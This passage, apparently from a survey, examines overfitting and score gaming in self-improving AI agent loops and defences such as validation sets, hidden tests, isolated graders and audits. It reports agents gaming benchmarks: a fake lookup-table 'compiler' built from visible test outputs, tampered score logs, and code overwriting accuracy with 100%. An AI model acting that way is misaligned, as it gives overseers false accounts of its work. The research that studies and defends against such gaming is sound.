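*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adapts these ideas to self-improving agents. Its method, REUSE, gives the loop only an accept-or-reject decision on each change. Even those decisions reveal some information, so REUSE divides its error allowance among all the possible histories of decisions. For example, ten decisions with at most two acceptances have 56 possible histories. If each gets an equal share of a 5% error allowance, the next change must pass a test at a level of about 0.09%. This stricter level accounts for the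 reuse of tasks between rounds, which breaks the guarantee of PACE, the betting test described earlier, but it will also reject many real improvements.

### Why did Kaggle contestants rarely overfit?

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign that the public scores were inflated, even though hidden tests leak easily. Among the best entries, any overfitting usually amounted to less than 1% in accuracy. Most of the exceptions were contests with very small test sets, or with public and private parts that differed systematically.

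Blum and Hardt had already suggested why reusing a held-out test often does little harm. A contestant who uses the public score only to check whether a new entry clearly beats the last one behaves much like the Ladder. Results from automatic tuning are less reassuring but not terrible. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which studies automatic searches for the best settings of machine-learning programs, found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs.

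Kaggle contestants saw the test questions but not the answers, and got back only a score. An agent that improves harnesses often reads complete logs, source code and the tests themselves, so it can write a rule for a particular task. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models put benchmark-specific behaviour into programs even when nobody prompts them to cheat. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit entries, while an agent running in a loop can try hundreds of designs.

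Agent test sets are also much smaller. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in total, and a harness search may use fewer than 50 of them. Two of the contests where Roelofs and colleagues blamed a tiny test set had 418 and 500 examples.

MLE-bench allows a closer comparison because it has AI agents compete in past Kaggle contests. The agents choose their final entry by its validation score. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that choosing by the real test score instead would raise the share of entries that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this difference to agents gaming the scores they report and to the use of the same validation data for both search and final choice. But some of the difference must be luck, since choosing by the test score also favours entries that happened to do well on that test.

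How hard an agent tries to raise its score also matters. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), researchers told AI agents to maximise their validation scores at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The study also gave agents feedback through the Ladder, which on classification tasks produced error margins narrow enough to show that the best models were real improvements on earlier ones.

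### Does choosing by a validation set help?

Ding and colleagues, who developed the method for dividing a gain into overfitting, extra computation and the rest, also tested the usual safeguard, a validation set. They added one to Meta-Harness and showed the proposer only the overall scores. After each search, they used a third set of tasks to test the harness with the best validation score and the one with the best score on the original selection tasks.

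Choosing by validation gave a better result in 10 of 16 cases and a worse one in 6. The average benefit was 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on the household game ALFWorld, but only 0.8 on the maths questions of LiveMath. On CREATE, which rewards varied answers, it made results slightly worse. In 14 of the 16 cases, the gain on the third set was still smaller than the gain measured during the search.

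This last comparison is demanding because the original gain was the best of many noisy scores. The validation sets were also small. LiveMath's had only 18 questions, so each was worth more than 5 points. Wang and colleagues used ten tasks to select the winning harness in their Terminal-Bench experiment, where evolution brought no average gain on new tasks. The change on the final tasks was +1.2 points for one model, 0.0 for another and −1.4 for the third. With a validation set of that size, developers can rule out a disastrous harness but can hardly tell which of two good ones is better.

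A validation set usually improves selection but does not reliably prevent overfitting. The 8-point improvement on two benchmarks is still worth having, especially since it requires only some extra tasks.

### SIREN: scoring the rule that picks the winner

A team that has plenty of tasks can run its final harness on new ones and report the result. With fewer tasks, it may want to use the same ones both to choose among the finalists and to estimate how well the choice will work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, offer a method for this called SIREN:

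1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of designs.
2. Take tasks that the search has not used and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score each design on the first half, and give designs with higher scores more weight.
4. Score the designs on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN uses separate tasks to set the weights and to measure the result. It then estimates the uncertainty by giving the tasks random weights, which avoids rerunning the search.

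The result estimates the performance of a selection rule, that is, how well designs from this shortlist would do on new tasks if somebody picked them by these weights. This is useful for comparing two search methods, but it doesn't estimate how good a particular winner is, which is what a customer who will use one specific harness wants to know.

The weights also matter. In the main experiments, they are proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. Three designs that score 30%, 35% and 40% would therefore get weights of 32%, 33% and 35%, which is almost the same as picking one at random. Zhang and colleagues use a smooth rule because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal designs, which would make error margins unreliable if the top scorer got all the weight. A team that deploys the top scorer would be using a different rule.

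The researchers tuned prompts for 11 models on maths and law questions, using two tuning methods. The usual practice, reporting the best prompt's score on the tasks used to choose it, gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above the SIREN rule's expected score. Much of that gap is a real difference in quality, because the SIREN rule chooses nearly at random and the best prompt is better than such a choice. A fairer comparison is with another method in the study, which repeatedly picked the top prompt on one half of the tasks and measured it on the other. The usual practice gave figures only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that method's. This overstatement is far smaller than the 13 to 20 points in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 tasks, partly because the search here had not used the tasks, which served only for the final choice.

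### Shortcuts that every task shares

All the methods so far rely on shortcuts failing on new tasks. A rule that recognises one particular bug will fail on them, but a rule that exploits how the whole benchmark was built will keep working.

LiveMath is the clearest case of a held-out test failing to protect selection. Ding and colleagues found that the option about a stronger provable result, which gave away the answer in the selection set, also appears in the validation and final sets. The harness evolved for a very small model got all 53 final questions with the giveaway right, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% on new questions looks like a fair result for a small model at research-level maths, and an ordinary held-out test would have confirmed it.

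On ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues kept some types of household chore out of the selection set, but the evolved harnesses still did almost perfectly on them. The proposer was probably trained on material about this well-known benchmark, so it could write recipes for chores that never appeared in the search.

Selecting on several benchmarks at once can make such shortcuts less useful. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so that a change has to work for all of them. It then tests the harness on held-out tasks and on five other benchmarks. The tests on other benchmarks resemble the outside tests of AIDE², and both provide much stronger evidence than new tasks from the same source.

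### CHASE: keep the tasks and change the format

Another approach is to change the benchmark's format without changing its questions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, call their version CHASE. One of their examples comes from OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Many questions depend on whether a figure is in thousands or millions of dollars, and 95.2% of the lines that state a unit in the bulletins come directly before a table. A harness that always looks for the unit there will do well on any new question about these bulletins, but it may fail on reports that put the unit in a footnote.

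CHASE has two agents with opposite jobs. The Proposer edits the harness, and the Challenger edits the format of the benchmark. Each round has four steps:

1. The Proposer improves the harness. The improvement must also hold up under every format change already in an archive.
2. The Challenger looks for a new format change that makes the improvement shrink, such as presenting search results differently.
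3. Automatic checks confirm that the questions, answers and evidence are the same as before. The system then measures the effect again on new tasks.
4. If the effect is large enough, the format change enters the archive.

After the last round, the system chooses the best harness that satisfies the archive and tests it on tasks that no earlier step has used.

A new format can make the tasks harder for every harness, so CHASE compares each harness with the original one in both formats:

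gain lost = gain in the usual format − gain in the changed format

On OfficeQA, the first new harness gained 8.2 points when search results appeared in their usual format, but did 5.1 points worse than the original when the Challenger changed how they looked. No second-round candidate withstood this change either. A third-round candidate with a gain of 4.1 points did, and it became the final harness.

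The table shows the gains on the final tasks of three benchmarks. HarnessEvolve, the main competing method, screens its changes with held-out tasks but never varies the format. Syn-Ledger is an artificial set of accounting problems with planted shortcuts, so its changed version removes shortcuts the researchers know about.

| Benchmark | Final tasks | HarnessEvolve, usual format | HarnessEvolve, changed | CHASE, usual format | CHASE, changed |
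|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | 208 | 11.70 | 3.04 | 5.29 | 23.08 |
| OfficeQA | 76 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.88 | 3.51 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 8.57 | 3.81 | 11.43 | 10.48 |

Syn-Ledger gives the strongest evidence that held-out tests can fail to protect selection. HarnessEvolve scored higher than CHASE on held-out tasks in the usual format, but most of its gain disappeared when the planted shortcuts were removed, while CHASE's gain grew. Selecting only on the usual format would therefore have chosen the wrong harness. Even the original harness fell from 81.9% to 15.2% without the shortcuts, so the model was relying heavily on them before any harness was evolved.

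The OfficeQA results don't show the same problem. HarnessEvolve's gain was slightly larger in the changed format, and all the gains are so small that they could easily be luck.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the change affected the layout of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output, neither of which should matter to a programmer. The test used 21 tasks, with five attempts at each. After the change, HarnessEvolve's lead over the original harness fell from nine successful attempts to four, while CHASE's fell from twelve (11.43 percentage points) to eleven (10.48 points). The exact figures are unreliable, because the plausible range for CHASE's gain in the usual format is 1.9 to 22.9 points.

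The comparison also favours CHASE, because its harness had to withstand the same format change to be selected, whereas HarnessEvolve had not encountered it before. A fairer test would use a format change new to both.

Zhu and colleagues prove that an archive of format changes can limit how much of a gain depends on shared shortcuts. The proof requires that some combination of the archived changes would remove every such shortcut, which nobody can check on a real benchmark. With 76 final tasks, the proof's allowance for sampling error alone is about 70 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. CHASE also leaves the questions unchanged, so it would probably miss LiveMath's giveaway, which is part of the questions.

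## What can be checked besides a held-out score?

Held-out tasks usually use the same kind of evaluator as the selection tasks. If that evaluator accepts sloppy repairs, it will accept them on new bugs too, and both scores will be too high. Detecting this requires a different kind of check, such as a review by the people who would have to maintain the repaired software.

### Would a maintainer accept the repair?

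In open-source projects, programmers propose changes as pull requests (PRs), and maintainers decide which to merge into the main version. SWE-bench replaces that decision with automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

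The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers approve 34% of its repairs. On this scale, approval averaged 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after adjusting for noise, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

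Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these shortcomings. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a repair after a maintainer commented on it.

Tests can pick the wrong design if some designs lose a larger share of their passing repairs at review than others, and METR's results suggest that this share varies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 repairs that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 produced 60, but the number that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Much of the newer model's progress consisted of repairs that now passed the tests but had poor code quality. A selection loop based on the tests would have counted that as a clear improvement. These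 results compare models rather than harnesses, but a change to a harness could have the same effect.

Maintainers' reviews are too noisy and expensive to guide every step of a search. Suppose maintainers would merge 30% of one harness's repairs and 36% of another's. With 50 reviews of each, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, larger than the 6-point difference. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary significance test would take about 950 reviews per harness, or more than five times as many in total as METR collected. Having maintainers review a sample of repairs from the finalist and the original harness is more practical and would at least reveal a large drop in quality.

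### Testing features together

Hidden tests can be cheaper than human reviewers, and they catch more if they are a different kind of test from the visible ones. *SpecBench* uses such tests on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets of tests.

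Most agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search strategy. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size predicted individual results only loosely.

In one run, the agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. The search first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later produced a program that only looked up results in a table and contained no compiler. The agent had filled the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it over the real compiler.

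Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joined tables. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

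Hidden tests still cover only what their authors thought of. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. It scored 97.8% on *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives a function too many arguments. The standard suite checks only valid programs, so it could not reveal the problem. The 83.3% is itself inflated, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that same suite.

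This kind of check more than doubles the number of tests a team needs. *SpecBench* has 2,783 hidden tests and 1,779 visible ones.

### Holdback groups

Online companies often test a new feature by showing it to a random half of their users. If the results are significantly better for that half, the company launches the feature for everyone. Because of the winner's curse, the launched features are on average less effective than they appeared in their tests. According to the summary in *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen's *Winner's Curse* (2018) shows that adding up the effects of only the significant experiments overstates their combined impact, and proposes a way to correct the bias.

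The bias can be large. Suppose an experiment has a true effect *a* and a standard error *σ*, and the company launches the feature if its measured effect exceeds *cσ*. The experiment then adds an expected overstatement to the company's total of

*σ* × *φ*(*c* − *a*/*σ*)

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve. In an invented example, a travel site tests 100 features, each of which would raise bookings by 0.2%. The standard error is also 0.2%, and the site launches a feature if its measured effect exceeds 0.4%. It launches about 16 features, whose measured effects add up to 8%. Their true effects add up to only 3.2%.

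A company can measure the total directly with a holdback group, a random set of users who never get the new features. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes such long-running groups as common practice. After the launches, the company compares bookings in the holdback group with everybody else's. In the example, if 5% of users are in the group and the comparison lasts as long as one experiment, the expected result is 3.2% with a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which is precise enough to rule out 8%.

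The comparison doesn't show which of the 16 features were useless. The company also has to maintain the old version, and the users in the group miss real improvements. Holdback groups are harder to use for features that connect people. If a new way of sharing photographs works only when both people have it, everyone with friends in the holdback group loses part of the benefit, so the comparison understates the feature's effect.

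A team could do the same for its bug-fixing agent by continuing to send a random 5% of new bugs to the original harness. This would measure the combined effect of all later changes, which may be much smaller than the sum of the gains the loop recorded.

The bias matters for organisations too, because many companies fund product teams according to the estimated effects of the features they launch. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) shows that this practice can greatly overstate what the teams achieved and send money to the wrong ones. A Bayesian correction solves the problem, but only if the company starts with the right beliefs about how effective features usually are. Choosing a rule for deciding what to launch by its past record has the same weakness. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a rule can look good on past experiments because it fits chance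 patterns in them, and then do badly on new ones.

### Why not select on outcomes?

Even if outcomes are what matter, one reason to select on something else is that outcomes arrive late. Deng, Du and colleagues (2023) count even a booking on Airbnb as a delayed outcome, because it comes after a series of searches and page views. A bad repair may cause no trouble until the software's next release. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ran 80 rounds in about two weeks, so an outcome that took a month would have arrived after the search ended. A team in a hurry will be tempted to use an earlier sign of success, which is another proxy.

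Outcomes are also noisy because they depend on much besides the design. Bookings, for example, are rare compared with page views. Many users also never encounter the feature that changed, and including those users in the comparison adds noise but no information about the feature.

Finally, people and designs can game an outcome once selection depends on it. If a loop selected harnesses by the share of their repairs that maintainers merge, a harness could win by trying to fix only trivial bugs or by describing its repairs more persuasively. Campbell's employment officers gamed job placements, which are also an outcome. METR adds that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code.

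Using an outcome check to stop a bad design or start an investigation is therefore safer than using it to rank candidates in every round. Even a veto applies some selection pressure, because bad designs that happen to pass it survive, but it gives the selection loop far less to optimise.

### Replacing the evaluator during the search

A long search against a fixed evaluator may exploit its weaknesses. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues evolved AI agents to write scientific papers for an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, although it agreed with known decisions only 78% of the time.

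Their Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator during the search. Each design contains an agent that does the task, an evaluator, and an agent that can edit both. For software repair, the search works like this:

1. Freeze one AI reviewer. It grades every repair until the next checkpoint, in addition to the ordinary tests, so that all the coding agents face the same standard.
2. Continue editing designs, which produces new reviewers as well as new coding agents. Score the reviewers on an "anchor", a fixed set of repairs already known to be right or wrong.
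3. At the checkpoint, compare the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor, using the cautious Beta estimate. Replace it only if a challenger does better.
4. After a replacement, delete every score that the old reviewer influenced and keep the rest. Grade old designs again only when the search returns to them.
5. Put the repairs that the old reviewer accepted into a pool. From then on, half of a reviewer's rating comes from accepting good repairs in the anchor, a quarter from rejecting bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting repairs in the pool.

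The reviewer does not change between checkpoints because scores from different reviewers are not comparable. If a lenient reviewer approved 45 of one agent's 50 repairs and a strict one approved 35 of another's, the second agent may well be better. Deleting the old scores prevents the first agent from keeping its unfair lead. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in the paper-writing task, they piled up and the system stopped replacing its reviewers.

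The pool is meant to train new reviewers to catch what the old one missed, but it contains everything the old one accepted, including good work. A reviewer can therefore improve its rating by rejecting correct repairs. This may be why the last reviewer in the DeepSWE search was so strict. On 337 repairs that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the faulty ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewers, and 47% of the correct ones, compared with 89%.

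The best coding agent from this search solved 82.1% of the held-out DeepSWE tasks, and the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. There were only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks (23 against 21) and could easily be luck. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

It is also doubtful that better reviewing produced the DeepSWE gain. The system replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it created the winning agent. All the reviewers before the last one accepted nearly everything and, as the paper acknowledges, gave the search almost no signal. The coding agent may have benefited more from sharing code with the reviewer, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both.

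The gains were larger in paper writing, which has no automatic test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the new system's best writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. All four reviewers preferred the new writer, including the three that came from other systems. However, no human expert judged the papers, and AI reviewers may share the same tastes. One reviewer on the panel accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Using the pool to select a reviewer helped with this bias. The selected reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones, though it should have accepted half of the human-written ones.

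The method also depends on the anchor. If the anchor is biased, the method will favour biased reviewers, and if the system compares enough reviewers on the same examples, it may select one that does well only on those examples. The method is not safe to use in fields with no reliable examples of good and bad work, which are the fields that most need better evaluators.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

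The slip in the bug-fixing agent's test-running tool raised its score because the scoring script trusted a log that the harness had written. The team could prevent this by separating the two:

1. The harness hands over only the source files it has changed.
2. A separate machine puts them into a fresh copy of the software and runs the original tests.
3. The scoring script counts any missing result as a failure.
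4. The script saves the score in a record that the harness and the proposer can read but not change.

The four checks that timed out would then count as failures. The candidate would score 27 instead of 31, and the loop would keep the incumbent, which fixes 30. A protected record would also stop the simpler tampering in Wang and colleagues' example, where two lines of code replace an agent's accuracy with 100% just before saving it.

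*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for 45 AI research tasks. An agent can run a validation script any number of times, but only its submission goes into a clean environment, where a hidden test scores it. Before accepting a task, the organisers check that the grader rejects a submission that changes nothing, and they have AI agents try to break the grader. A model then checks the full record of each trial for broken rules before the trial's score counts. Yi and Gosai don't say how many exploits these checks found, so it is hard to tell which checks are worth the effort.

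The best evidence for isolation comes from systems that lacked it, such as the benchmarks the Berkeley team's agent exploited. The private grade in AIDE² is a weaker form of isolation.

Isolation does not help when the trick is part of the submission. The fake compiler in *SpecBench* would work just as well on a separate machine if that machine ran the visible tests. Separate tests also take extra computing time. Hiding their results makes failures harder for the proposer to diagnose, unless it can study another set of tasks in full.

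### Which changes should a team audit?

Isolation protects the official score but not an agent's own notes and logs, which its descendants may rely on. Somebody has to read the changes to those records to find tampering.

Asking an agent to check itself for gaming is easy but unreliable. In an earlier study, included in an appendix to *SpecBench*, agents optimising kernels paused after each improvement to consider whether they were exploiting the benchmark. The share of cases with gaming fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of algorithm problems the same routine raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

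A separate AI auditor adds little to the cost of a search. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than half a cent per change audited and GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 cents. At Sol's price, auditing all 80 rounds of a DGM search would cost about $11, while the search itself cost about $22,000. If a model does the reading, then, there is little reason to audit only a sample. The main expense of auditing is having people follow up the flags, many of which are false alarms.

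If people have to read every change themselves, sampling is tempting. But suppose a design has several accepted changes in its ancestry and one of them is tampered. If the team audits a random 20% of accepted changes, it has an 80% chance of missing that one, even if its auditors never make a mistake. With *k* tampered changes, the chance of missing all of them is

0.8^*k*

and the chance of missing at least one is

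1 − 0.2^*k*

The table compares this with an AI auditor that reads every change but finds only 75% of the tampering, about the same share as Luna. The comparison assumes that the auditor's misses are independent.

| Tampered changes in the ancestry | 20% sample: misses all | 20% sample: misses at least one | Full audit: misses all | Full audit: misses at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
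| 3 | 51% | 99% | 2% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | Over 99% | 0.1% | 76% |

Auditing everything imperfectly is much better than auditing a fifth of it perfectly. An imperfect audit can still miss some tampering, so one confirmed case should prompt a closer audit of the whole lineage. The larger numbers in the table are realistic if most flags are correct, since the final best agents of DGM and HyperAgents had several flagged edits on average. Real auditors will do worse than the results in the table if they keep missing the same kind of tampering.

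A team should audit every ancestor of any design it plans to use. This may be less work than it sounds, because most designs in an archive are not ancestors of the winner. For example, the best coding agent in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's DeepSWE search came from a chain of five steps in an archive of 82 designs. The team should also audit changes to scoring, logging or record-keeping, and changes that come with a sudden jump in score, before the loop accepts them.

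Random samples are better for estimating how common tampering is. If a team audits 100 of 500 changes at random and finds five cases of tampering, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. Random audits can also deter people from tampering, but not a proposer that never learns the results.

### What happens to the descendants?

When an audit confirms tampering in a design, the scores of all its descendants become unreliable, but their code may still be good. Suppose a tampered harness fixes 27 bugs but scores 31, and two later changes raise the score to 36. The team removes the tampering from the newest version and reruns it with a sound scoring script. If it now fixes 32 bugs, the team should keep it, because the last clean harness fixes 30. If it fixes only 29, the team should go back to the clean harness. The team can't just subtract the original four extra points from 36, because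 the later changes may have altered how many checks time out.

The false scores may also have affected other designs. An honest candidate that fixed 31 bugs would have lost to the tampered harness, so the team should test it again. In searches that choose parents by their whole family's success rate, false successes also count towards the rate of every ancestor, including clean ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's deletion method would help because it records which evaluators influenced each score, so it can delete the affected scores and recalculate every family's success rate.

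Tampered code is harder to remove from Meta Agent Search, because its designs have no single parent and the proposer may have copied the code from anywhere in the archive. The team would have to search every later design for it.

Retesting every descendant can be expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost DGM about $350, so testing 20 descendants would cost about $7,000, nearly a third of the cost of the original search. It makes more sense to clean and retest the few most promising descendants and delete the rest. If the tampering also misled the proposer about what to change, the team may do better to restart from the last clean ancestor.
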